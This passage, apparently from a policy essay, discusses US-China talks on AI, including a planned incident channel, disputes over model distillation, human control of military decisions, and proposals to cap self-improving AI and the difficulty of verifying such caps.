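The two governments have nonetheless begun to talk. After a summit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November, and a communication channel for serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compare the channel to the Cold War's red telephone, but that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent, who worked on the channel in the talks before the summit, had threatened in July to sanction Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft.

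American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete promises. In September, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, China's commerce ministry responded to the American security agencies' accusations by claiming that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models".

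When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they discussed human involvement in military decisions, among other subjects. This is probably the easiest subject for them, since Joe Biden and Xi had already affirmed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control doesn't require either country to build AI more slowly. At the same summit, Trump rejected global rules that might slow American AI, and Xi called for "AI for all".

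Amodei's plan for China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, with a speed limit on self-improving AI just below the pause. He compares that limit to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly like one answering users' questions from the outside. It adds that the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited only the nuclear tests that other countries could detect, and so excluded underground tests.

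The same article cites a formal model of two racing countries, in which the laggard stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, the incident channel could matter more for pacing than its modest purpose suggests, because Chinese leaders would be more likely to fear what happened at OpenAI in July if American officials told them in detail how it happened.
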